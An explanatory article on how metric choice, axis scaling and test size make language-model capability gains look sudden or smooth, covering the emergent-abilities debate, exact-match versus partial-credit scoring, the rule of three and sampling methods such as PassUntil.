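# How the choice of metric makes AI progress look smooth or sudden, and how to design benchmarks that are not misread

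## What does it mean for an AI capability to appear suddenly?

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. On many benchmarks, scores rise steadily from one system to the next, but on others they stay near zero, or near the score for random guessing, across several sizes of system and then rise sharply. Since 2022, researchers have called abilities that appear this way "emergent" and have debated how much of the abruptness comes from the systems and how much from the way they are measured.

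Most of the argument concerns language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next.

### One sum, scored three ways

Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. The arithmetic test that OpenAI gave GPT-3 in 2020 contained items like "What is 556 plus 497?", to which the answer is 1053. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, in this example the most likely one. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example also treats each digit as one token.

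Suppose the correct answer is 1053. A smaller model gives its four digits probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, each on the condition that the digits before it are right. A larger model gives them 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7. For the third digit, both models give 4 a higher probability than 5, so both write 1043. This error comes from not carrying a one, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 often made the same mistake.

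A metric is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a number. Exact match gives 1 if the whole answer equals the target and 0 otherwise, so both models get 0. Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a specified answer. Multiplying the four digits' probabilities gives 0.02 for the smaller model and about 0.20 for the larger, so their log-likelihoods, using natural logarithms, are −3.91 and −1.60. Cross-entropy loss is the average negative log-likelihood per token, so lower is better.

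| Metric | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Log-likelihood of "1053" | −3.91 | −1.60 |
| Cross-entropy loss per token | 0.98 | 0.40 |

The larger model puts ten times as much probability on the right answer, and exact match registers none of it.

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, asked GPT-3 models of different sizes what 6 times 4 is and recorded the probability of each possible answer. The loss on the correct answer improved smoothly with size, but the kind of answer the models favoured changed. The smallest models favoured small numbers close to those in the question, somewhat larger ones began to favour multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest chose 24 with confidence. So the loss can improve smoothly while the answers go through what look like quite different stages.

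### The smooth part

Training a language model consists of adjusting it to lower its cross-entropy loss on text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how that loss depends on training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. When developers spend the compute efficiently, the loss on text outside the training set follows a power law:

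L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is training compute and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a reduction of about 11%. Kaplan and colleagues found that this relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and Brown and colleagues saw only small deviations when GPT-3 extended the trend by two more orders of magnitude.

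A power law is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications. It is a fit to data rather than a law of nature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, adds a minimum loss and treats the curve as a local model because its slope can differ between regimes. Even so, the pattern was reliable enough for developers to plan expensive training runs around it.

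### The reports of 2020 to 2022

GPT-3 was the largest of eight models that Brown and colleagues trained, all on the same amount of text. They wrote 2,000 items for each of ten kinds of arithmetic problem and counted only exactly correct answers. These are the results for three-digit addition with worked examples in the prompt (the "few-shot" setting).

| Parameters | Training compute (10²¹ operations) | Three-digit sums correct |
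|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.225 | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 0.641 | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 1.37 | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.38 | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.77 | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 12.0 | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 23.1 | 8.40% |
| 175 billion | 314 | 80.4% |

(Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.) The loss of these same eight models fell along the smooth curve.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) made this contrast the thesis of *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They added the case of Gopher, a DeepMind model family, on a multiple-choice test of language understanding where guessing earns 25%. Versions below 6 billion parameters stayed under 30%, and the version with 280 billion reached 60%. They argue that smooth and abrupt progress can coexist because any one task is a tiny slice of everything a model does. They compare this to weather,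 where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

BIG-bench, a collaborative benchmark released in 2022, provided many more examples of sudden jumps. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, 450 researchers assembled its 204 tasks. Performance rose smoothly with model size on most tasks, but on others it stayed near zero for a while and then jumped, which the BIG-bench team called "breakthrough" behaviour. These tasks included transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, unscrambling a word and answering questions in Persian.

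*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that small models lack and large models have, and this became the common definition. Performance stays near random until training compute reaches some threshold, then rises well above random. The paper's table of examples ranges from adding eight-digit numbers with written-out working, an ability that appears at about 9 × 10¹⁹ training operations, to Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, at 2.5 × 10²⁴. Wei later collected the reported cases in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*.

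Wei and colleagues pointed out that the threshold for an ability can change over time. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion did no better than chance, while Google's PaLM did better than chance with 62 billion parameters and less training compute. Better training data is one likely reason.

### Sharp and unpredictable are separate claims

"Emergent" packs two claims into one word. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, separated them: sharpness, meaning that the ability goes from absent to present almost at once, and unpredictability, meaning that nobody could foresee the model size at which this happens. (They went on to argue that both are largely products of how researchers score the answers, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, now presents the suddenness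 as contested.)

A capability can appear abruptly and still be predictable. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studies small language models that learn to continue repeated patterns, a skill that appears abruptly during training. An internal component that looks back one token forms earlier. Across 30 training runs of identical design, the time when this component formed predicted almost perfectly when the skill would appear (a rank correlation of 0.977), with a median warning of 975 training steps, or about 15% of the run. However, the component also formed in all ten runs on an artificial language where looking back one token is useful in itself but the skill could not develop. Only a fuller check of the mechanism avoided these false alarms. So far, the method covers only small models and skills whose precursors researchers already know.

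A curve can also be both gradual and unpredictable. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei considers the objection that accuracy would rise continuously if someone trained enough models of intermediate sizes. Wei grants that this is reasonable in theory but argues that it changes little, because accuracy is flat below the threshold and extrapolating from those points would not predict even a gradual rise.

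The 2022 definition blurs the two claims by treating an ability that is "absent in smaller models, present in larger ones" as "thus" unpredictable by extrapolating smaller models' performance. Extrapolating the same score may well fail, but some other measurement on the small models could still predict the ability, as the internal component did. The definition also sets no minimum model size. A model with one or two parameters can do nothing, so nearly every ability would count as emergent. Wei accepts that naming a minimum size would help. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, leaves open whether an ability should count as emergent if it looks sudden under a yes-or-no metric and continuous under a finer one.

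Unpredictable gains in capability have misled experts. When GPT-3 failed the Word in Context test, its developers suspected the problem was that the model reads text in one direction only, and they suggested trying a two-directional model of similar size. Wei and colleagues report that PaLM later scored above chance on the test without that change, just because it was much larger.

### Three horizontal axes

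Researchers plot "sudden" improvement against at least three different things, and a jump on one axis need not be a jump on another.

The GPT-3 table and most claims about emergence compare separately trained models by training compute. Some papers use the number of parameters instead. The curves usually have the same shape, because bigger models mostly get more compute, but the two measures don't always rise together. DeepMind's Chinchilla was trained with about as much compute as Gopher but has a quarter of the parameters.

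Progress can also be measured over training steps within a single model. On this axis, a skill appears suddenly when the model lacks it at one step and has it shortly afterwards. Ganguli and colleagues mention that researchers have seen this on small algorithmic tasks, where it is called "grokking". Sudden learning within one run is weak evidence of sudden improvement across runs. If thirty models each learn a skill abruptly but at different steps, their average score rises gradually.

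Most news coverage tracks AI progress by release date across the whole industry, as do charts of time horizons, which measure the length of task a system can complete. Plotting by date combines the effects of changes in compute, data, training methods and the ways people use the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example in which compute was not the cause. Models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. The improvement looks sudden when plotted by date, though it did not require training a larger model.

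Whether progress looks sudden depends on the scale of an axis as well as on what it measures. Suppose a score rises in proportion to compute, so that four models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, score 0.08%, 0.8%, 8% and 80%. If compute is plotted on a linear axis, these points form a straight line. If it is plotted on a logarithmic axis, they stay nearly flat and then rise steeply.

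GPT-3's addition scores rise almost linearly with compute: a straight line from zero to the largest model's 80.4% passes within 2.5 percentage points of all seven other models. Whether the curve flattens or steepens at the end depends on the compute axis. Between the 6.7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, accuracy rises by 0.68 points per additional 10²¹ operations, and between the 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models by only 0.25, so the curve flattens on a linear axis. Per tenfold increase in compute, the same two stretches gain 26 and 64 points, so the curve steepens on a logarithmic axis.

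A straight line that fits the scores on a linear axis does not mean there was no jump. Seven of the eight models are in the leftmost 8% of the axis, all with low scores, so almost any line that starts near zero will pass close to them. No one could have drawn this line beforehand, either. Extending a line from zero through the 6.7-billion-parameter model gives 24% for the largest model, and extending one through the 13-billion-parameter model gives 114%. Wei replotted the addition results on a linear axis and could still see the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Wei also defends the logarithmic axis, arguing that developers enlarge models by multiples; PaLM, for instance, came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. That is a good reason to use the axis for planning, but a sharp rise on such a graph is not evidence of a threshold inside the model.

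### Why it matters

Developers can estimate a large model's loss before they train it, but governments, customers and the developers' own safety staff mostly want to know whether the model will be able to do a particular task, such as finding a security hole in widely used software. Ganguli and colleagues warned that harmful abilities might be missing from smaller models and present in larger ones, in which case tests on the smaller models would be falsely reassuring.

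If a dangerous ability grows gradually, testers can catch it while it is still weak, even if nobody foresaw it. If it arrives sharply but predictably, there is time to prepare. The worst case is an ability that arrives both sharply and unpredictably. How common this is remains in dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are and cannot yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

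## How does exact-match scoring make gradual improvement look sudden?

Under exact-match scoring, a long answer counts as correct only if every token is right. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this requirement can make steady progress look like a sudden leap, and that it accounts for many of the emergent abilities reported up to 2022.

### From loss to exact match

Suppose that the cross-entropy loss on the tokens of the correct answer falls as a power law in N, the number of parameters:

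loss = (N / c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative

The exact formula is only for illustration. The argument needs the loss to fall smoothly and nothing more. Undoing the logarithm in the loss recovers the probability that the model gives to the correct token:

p = exp(−loss)

If an answer has L tokens, and each is right with probability p regardless of the others, the chance that all of them are right is

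exact match ≈ p^L = exp(−L × loss)

Schaeffer and colleagues compare this with token edit distance, which is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Writing 1043 instead of 1053 gives a distance of 1. Leaving insertions and deletions aside, the expected distance is the number of tokens times the chance that each is wrong:

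token edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

Doubling the length of the answer doubles the edit distance, but it squares the exact-match score. A score of 10% becomes 1%.

The table applies these formulas to five imaginary models. The second column gives each model's size as a multiple of the smallest model's, with α set to −0.5 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| p | Relative size | Exact match, 1 token | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens | Edit distance, 20 tokens |
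|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 3.1% | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 0.7 | 3.8 | 70% | 16.8% | 0.08% | 6 |
| 0.9 | 43 | 90% | 59.0% | 12.2% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 183 | 95% | 77.4% | 35.8% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 4,757 | 99% | 95.1% | 81.8% | 0.2 |

Someone who saw only the one-token column would conclude that even the smallest model could do the task half the time and that larger models did it more reliably. The five-token column suggests a weak ability that improved sharply among the mid-sized models. In the 20-token column, two models seem unable to do the task (both would probably score zero on a 100-item test), the third occasionally succeeds, and the last usually does. The edit distances suggest that errors shrink steadily as models get larger.

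The columns also differ in when they show progress. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 20 points to the one-token score but less than a tenth of a point to the 20-token score. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 4 points to the one-token score and 46 to the 20-token score.

Longer answers make the exact-match curve steeper when it is plotted against p, but under this power law they only move it to the right when it is plotted against the logarithm of model size. Multiplying L by 20 has the same effect on exact match as multiplying the loss by 20, and with α at −0.5 a model needs 400 times as many parameters to make up for that. The 20-token curve is therefore the one-token curve shifted right by a factor of 400, so the available models fall on a different part of it. The smallest model is already halfway up the one-token curve, but on the 20-token curve it is far out on the flat stretch that makes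 the later rise surprising.

### The step in multiple-choice scoring

Multiple-choice items need a different explanation, because the answer may be a single letter. BIG-bench's multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. Here are four imaginary models answering one item with four options.

| Model | Correct option | Strongest rival | Each other option | Multiple-choice grade | Brier score |
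|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.56 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.35 |

The grade changes only between B and C, when the correct option overtakes the strongest wrong option, even though the correct option gains least there.

The Brier score is the squared error of the model's stated probabilities, so lower is better. With several options, it is the sum of the squared differences between each option's probability and its correct value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. For model A this gives 0.8² + 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.88. The score improves with every model because it depends on how much probability the correct option has, even when another option has more.

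A benchmark averages many items, so a step on each item produces a jump in the average only when many items step at about the same model size. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats a benchmark score as the share of cases in which a hidden continuous quantity exceeds a threshold. In multiple choice, the quantity is the correct option's lead over its strongest rival, and the threshold is zero. If the leads are similar across items, they cross zero together and the score jumps. The score rises gradually if the leads vary a lot, because the items cross one by one. Weak models also tend to score near chance rather than zero, since they favour the correct option on some items by accident.

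*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) examined OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench. Larger models gave more probability to both the correct and the incorrect options. On six tasks with the "breakthrough" pattern, accuracy rose sharply at about the point where the probabilities of the correct and incorrect options began to diverge. A correct option can therefore become steadily more likely for a long time without affecting the score, because the incorrect options become more likely too. Performance on the same six tasks improved smoothly when the researchers scored the models at many points during training instead of only at the end.

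### What Schaeffer and colleagues tested

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI's public interface offered in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They gave each model two worked examples, then asked it to multiply two two-digit numbers or add two four-digit numbers. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy stayed flat and then rose suddenly as the models got larger. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, the models improved steadily. As the algebra predicts, longer answers lowered exact-match accuracy roughly geometrically and increased edit distance roughly in proportion to their length.

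Both graphs score the same outputs, so the difference in shape comes from the metric alone. It is harder to tell whether the edit-distance curve is smooth, because there are only four models and the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the second largest.

Their second test covered models that they could not query. If jumps came from the models, they reasoned, a task that showed a jump under one metric should show it under any reasonable metric. They looked for jumps in the published BIG-bench results with an "emergence score":

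emergence score = (highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared change between neighbouring models)

The score is positive if the highest result comes from a larger model than the lowest, and negative otherwise. Five models with results of 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 get an emergence score of 4. Results of 1, 2, 1, 2 and 80 get 79, because the one big change doesn't affect the median. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) explains that the measure comes from the BIG-bench team, who called it "breakthroughness" and paired it with a "linearity" score that uses the mean instead of the median. The two sets of results get linearity scores of about 4 and 2.

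At most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence on any task. A high emergence score only hints at emergence, because a series of nearly identical low results can inflate the score by making its denominator tiny. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore also checked Jason Wei's hand-annotated list of emergent abilities. Those abilities appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, and two of these, multiple-choice grade and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

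The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-bench results used those two metrics. If most tasks used them, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. The stronger evidence is that BIG-bench often scored the same task in several ways, and the other metrics showed no jump.

The meta-analysis also raises the problem of multiple comparisons. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, some combinations will look like a jump by luck. (Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of combinations at about a million, but their figures multiply to 88,000, which is still plenty.)

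The third test used outputs from Google's LaMDA that BIG-bench had made available. It took tasks on which LaMDA showed an emergent ability under the multiple-choice grade and rescored the outputs with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. Switching to a continuous metric does not always remove jumps, however. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports jumps that remain under the Brier score, and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes abrupt rises in the probability of the correct token.

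Finally, they created jumps on purpose. They chose image models because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported abrupt abilities there.

- They trained small networks called autoencoders to compress and rebuild photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, and an "ability" to reconstruct images appeared suddenly.
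- They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually, but the share of sequences in which every character was right rose sharply.
- They obtained a similar jump from an older type of image network on handwritten digits, again by requiring a whole set of answers to be right.

These experiments prove that a metric can make gradual improvement look sudden, but they can't prove that this caused the jumps seen in language models. The paper's wording changed to reflect this. In their May 2023 preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the version published later that year, they wrote that it was possibly responsible for some of them, and that some abilities might really appear abruptly.

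### Do tokens fail independently?

Calculating exact-match accuracy as p^L assumes that token errors are independent and that all tokens are equally hard. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption is true.

When a language model gets one digit of an answer wrong, it can become more likely to get another wrong. The last digit of 592 × 392 takes one easy step, since 2 × 2 is 4. But Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, found that two Llama 2 models wrote the 4 in only about 20% of samples, although they were confidently right about the first digit, which depends on the whole calculation. The models did better on the last digit when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits, even though those digits have no mathematical bearing on it. On products of two five-digit numbers, the larger model's probability for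 the correct last digit rose from 0.13 to 0.43.

Difficulty also varies by position. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) reports a U-shaped pattern in multiplication: two other models do well on the first and last digits and badly on the middle ones. The two papers' results differ on the last digit, but neither found the same accuracy p at every position, as the formula assumes.

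This affects the exact-match formula less than one might expect. Researchers measure the loss on each token with the correct earlier tokens in place, as in the example of 1053. Multiplying the token probabilities from that measurement gives the exact chance that the model will produce the whole answer when each token is drawn at random according to its probability. This holds even if errors are not independent and some positions are harder than others. But if one mistake leads to others, the edit-distance formula, L(1 − p), underestimates the true distance.

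Averaging p over items is a more serious problem. Suppose p is 0.99 on half of the items and 0.81 on the other half, so that it averages 0.90. With 20 tokens, the formula gives 12% for the average p, but the real score is 42%, nearly all of it from the easy half. Arithmetic items do differ in difficulty. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) found that when models added 20-digit numbers, almost all the failures were on sums with at least three carries, including at least two in a row. This variation makes exact match rise earlier and more gradually than p^L suggests.

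Exact-match scores also depend on how the software picks tokens. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, a model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.6 will produce a particular 20-token answer about once in 27,000 attempts. If the software always takes the most likely token, the same model gets the answer right every time, because that token is always the correct one. With this second method, as in multiple choice, the correct option must overtake every alternative in probability, but here it must do so at every token. Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 both ways.

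For longer tasks, the geometric formula can fail outright. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave three reasoning models eight kinds of repetitive task, including multiplication and reversing lists, in 200,000 prompts. They found that p^L fitted badly. In their account, small errors in the model's attention mechanism, which selects the earlier tokens to use at each step, accumulate until they cross a threshold. Their formula has two fitted numbers: a noise rate r, and the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, it reduces to

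accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0025, accuracy is 98% at length 10, 63% at length 20 and 22% at length 40. A p^L curve through the same middle point would give 80% and 40% at the two ends, so it understates how abruptly longer tasks start to fail. The formula fitted well in almost every case. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for different lengths, and it worked again once the prompt prescribed a method. The answers in the GPT-3 tests had at most five digits, too few to tell the two formulas apart with any confidence.

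In ordinary prose, the number of tokens overstates the number of chances to fail. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) separates a few key tokens, such as those that carry a factual claim or a logical connection, from the many that follow easily from the surrounding text. If an answer has five key tokens, each right 90% of the time, and the rest are nearly certain to be right, the success rate is about 59% whether the answer has 20 tokens or 500. L is then better read as the number of key tokens.

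The three-digit addition scores that Brown and colleagues published for GPT-3 provide a check on this reasoning. If exact match is exp(−L × loss), the negative logarithm of the score is proportional to the loss, whatever L is. Between the models with 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, training compute grew 53-fold and the implied loss fell by 28%. Between 6.7 billion and 13 billion, compute nearly doubled and the implied loss fell by 47%. A single power law can't produce both changes. Variation between items may be the reason: the smaller models got only 3 to 18 of the 2,000 sums right, and if those were unusually easy, the loss on a typical sum was higher than the scores imply. Alternatively, the loss on these sums may really have dropped abruptly. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so p^L with a smooth loss is a possible but unestablished explanation for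 this well-known example.

### Credit for wrong answers

According to Quanta Magazine, Koyejo argues for partial credit because 376 is a much better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34. Wei objects that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants only 38, and that any rule for giving credit to 37 would be arbitrary.

Edit distance is open to this objection even if one shares Koyejo's intuition, because it measures how much of the text is right, which is only loosely related to how close the number is. If the correct sum is 378, the answers 376 and 978 each have one wrong digit, but the first is off by 2 and the second by 600. If the correct answer is 1000, an answer of 999 is off by 1 but needs four edits.

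Wrong answers can contain information about what a model has learned, but exact-match scoring discards it. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave several small models 16,991 multiplication problems. Qwen3.5-2B, which has 2 billion parameters, got 56.4% of them right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave still matched the correct one in being odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% for guessing. But the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B got more problems right (60.8%) while showing this odd-or-even pattern much more weakly, so a stronger pattern in a model's errors doesn't guarantee a higher score.

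An answer that is 1% off is good enough for a crowd estimate but not for an invoice. Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, uses the analogy of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows gradually with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Both measures are accurate, and which one matters depends on whether the task has a threshold for success. Barak thinks it often does, because many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, consist of steps that must all succeed. On such tasks, the sharp rise reflects a real change in how useful the model is, even if nothing abrupt happened inside it. Schaeffer and colleagues allow for this, saying that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences and that they know of no studies measuring whether people judge answers as all-or-nothing.

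Partial credit does not guarantee a smooth curve. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, compares runs of one, two, three and four words with a reference text and multiplies the results, so a zero for any run length makes the whole score zero. A perfect three-word answer can score 0 because it contains no run of four words. In simulations, BLEU and a related metric called ROUGE-L-Sum both fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly. One of Wei's replies is that on some BIG-bench tasks, several metrics with partial credit rise sharply at the same point as exact match. This is good evidence against the metric explanation only if those metrics don't also make gradual improvement look sudden.

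### Smooth in hindsight

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored known jumps in performance. They correctly predicted how scores would change with the metric or the length of the answer, but they did not predict what a larger, untested model would score. An ability is called "emergent" if it appears sharply and unpredictably. Their results are strong evidence against the sharpness, but much weaker evidence against the unpredictability.

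Wei says in the 2023 reply that a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if it let people predict the score they care about, but that Wei had seen no substantial evidence that any did. Wei and colleagues had noticed the loss improving in small models whose accuracy was still flat, but they could not use this to forecast when accuracy would rise.

Converting per-token accuracy, p, into an exact-match score hides early progress and also magnifies small forecasting errors, which is one reason forecasting is difficult. Suppose a developer extrapolates from small models and predicts that p will be 0.95, and it turns out to be 0.97. The forecast is excellent for single tokens, but on 20-token answers the developer expected a score of 36% and gets 54%.

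The developer also has to know which parts of the task have success rates that can be multiplied. For addition, the parts are the digits. Barak points out that for many real tasks nobody knows how to divide the work into simpler, predictable parts, especially before a model has solved the task. For example, someone who wants to forecast whether the next model will find a certain kind of security flaw may not know which smaller steps to measure.

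With some 40 metrics available, a researcher looking for either a jump or a smooth curve will probably find it. A fair test would fix the metric in advance, fit the curve to small models only, and publish the predicted exact-match score before anyone runs the large model.

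## How many test questions separate "never succeeds" from "rarely succeeds"?

When exact-match scoring lowers a model's success rate below 1%, the model will score zero on most tests. A zero on a short test is therefore weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

### What a zero rules out

Suppose a model succeeds on each item with probability p, regardless of how it does on the others. It fails any one item with probability 1 − p, so the chance that it fails all n of them is

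P(no successes) = (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 61% chance (0.99^50) of scoring zero on 50 questions and a 5% chance of scoring zero on 300.

The same formula shows how high p could be after a score of zero. By convention, statisticians treat a rate as plausible if it would produce a zero at least 5% of the time. The highest such rate solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

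| Items, all failed | Chance of this if the true rate is 1% | Highest plausible rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.82 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 0.61 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.05 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Medical researchers face the same problem when nobody in a small trial suffers a side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact upper limit on the true rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and warn against concluding that the treatment is harmless. In their example, up to 31% of patients on a first dose of the cancer drug cisplatin lose some hearing permanently. If seven patients also take a protective drug and none loses hearing, the researchers can conclude only, with 90% confidence, that the rate is below 31%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*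 notes that drug regulators use the rule of three, which can make unseen side effects look more common than they are because it gives an upper limit and the true rate may be far lower.

A test's resolution is the smallest difference in success rate it can detect. Schaeffer and colleagues set it at 1/n, because scores on n questions can only be multiples of 1/n. The differences a test can reliably detect are larger than this gap between possible scores. For example, scores on a 50-question test move in steps of 2 percentage points, but a score of zero can't rule out a true success rate of 5%.

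GPT-3's three-digit addition scores show how a test with too few questions can make gradual improvement look sudden. On 2,000 sums, the six smallest models got between 0.15% and 0.90% right. If the test had contained only 50 sums, there would have been about a one-in-five chance that all six scored zero, while the two largest models would have got about 4 and 40 right. In that case, the graph would have shown six models with no ability and then a sharp rise, even though the sixth-smallest model was six times as accurate as the smallest.

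Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by writing extra multiplication and addition items for the four GPT-3 models they studied. They kept exact-match scoring, and all four models scored above chance. Chance is a low bar, since a random four-digit guess is right about once in 9,000 tries, but beating it shows that the smaller models had some ability. They plotted these results on a logarithmic vertical axis, and on a linear one the small models' scores would still look close to zero.

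Writing enough items soon becomes impractical as answers get longer. A model that gets 70% of tokens right produces a correct 20-token answer about 0.08% of the time, so a tester needs about 3,750 items for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If the model gets 50% of tokens right, the tester needs about 3 million items.

### Sampling until a success

The alternative is to make more attempts at each item. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, introduced a method called PassUntil. The model answers an item repeatedly, sampling its tokens at random, until it has succeeded r times (usually 1 or 2). If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They capped attempts at 10,000 or 100,000, depending on the task.

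They trained two series of models, one on code and the other on a mixture of code and general text. Each had seven sizes, from 0.03 billion to 2.4 billion parameters. They then used the six smaller models to predict the success rate of the largest, assuming that

success rate = exp(−c × N^−α)

This is the previous section's exact-match formula in a slightly different form. N is again the number of parameters, and c and α are positive constants fitted to the data.

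The researchers fitted a single curve to the whole test for one version of the prediction and a separate curve to each item for the other, because success rates on different items rise at very different speeds. Between the smallest model and the sixth, the success rate on one programming problem rose from 0.4% to 80%, while on another it rose from zero to 0.8%. For items that the small models rarely or never solved, the researchers also used the loss on the correct answer.

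| Test and model series | Actual rate | Predicted, one curve | Predicted, curve per item | Relative error, curve per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, mixture | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding, mixture | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie (naming films), mixture | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% | 19% |

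The headline error of 0.05% is the lowest of four, and the largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest. Even so, the method predicted scores that ordinary testing could hardly have measured. With one attempt at each of the 41 Emoji Movie items, the largest model would have scored zero about nine times in ten.

Measuring such low rates requires a grader that almost never accepts a wrong answer. Hu and colleagues accepted any answer that contained the film's title, so a model could pass by accident if the title was a common word such as "it". They removed 9 of the original 50 items for this reason. A grader that wrongly accepts one answer in a thousand barely affects a score of 60%, but it could produce all of a 0.1% score. The method also doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide any small ability.

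The estimate r/K tends to be too high when r is small. If the true rate is 1% and sampling stops at the first success, the average estimate is 4.7%, because an occasional success on the first try counts as 100%. Waiting for at least two successes and dividing r − 1 by K − 1 removes this bias.

More attempts per question can't make up for too few questions. Suppose a model always solves 1% of questions of a certain kind and never solves the rest. A test of 50 such questions has a 61% chance of including none that the model can solve, in which case the model scores zero however many attempts it gets.

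On three of eight BIG-bench tasks about unusual patterns, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts per item. On the other five, success rates rose faster than the formula allows, so finer measurement does not make every ability predictable. A success rate of one in 10,000 matters more in practice if the user can try many times and recognise a correct answer.

A single success can be much more informative than a single failure. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem. But models will usually score zero on a test made of such problems, which provides little information. Once models solve some of the items, comparing the models requires the same statistics as any other test.

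### Is a five-point gain real?

Scores well above zero are also uncertain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible items. The standard error is the typical distance between a model's score on the test and its average over the whole pool. For items marked right or wrong, a score s on n independent items has

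standard error = √(s(1 − s) / n)

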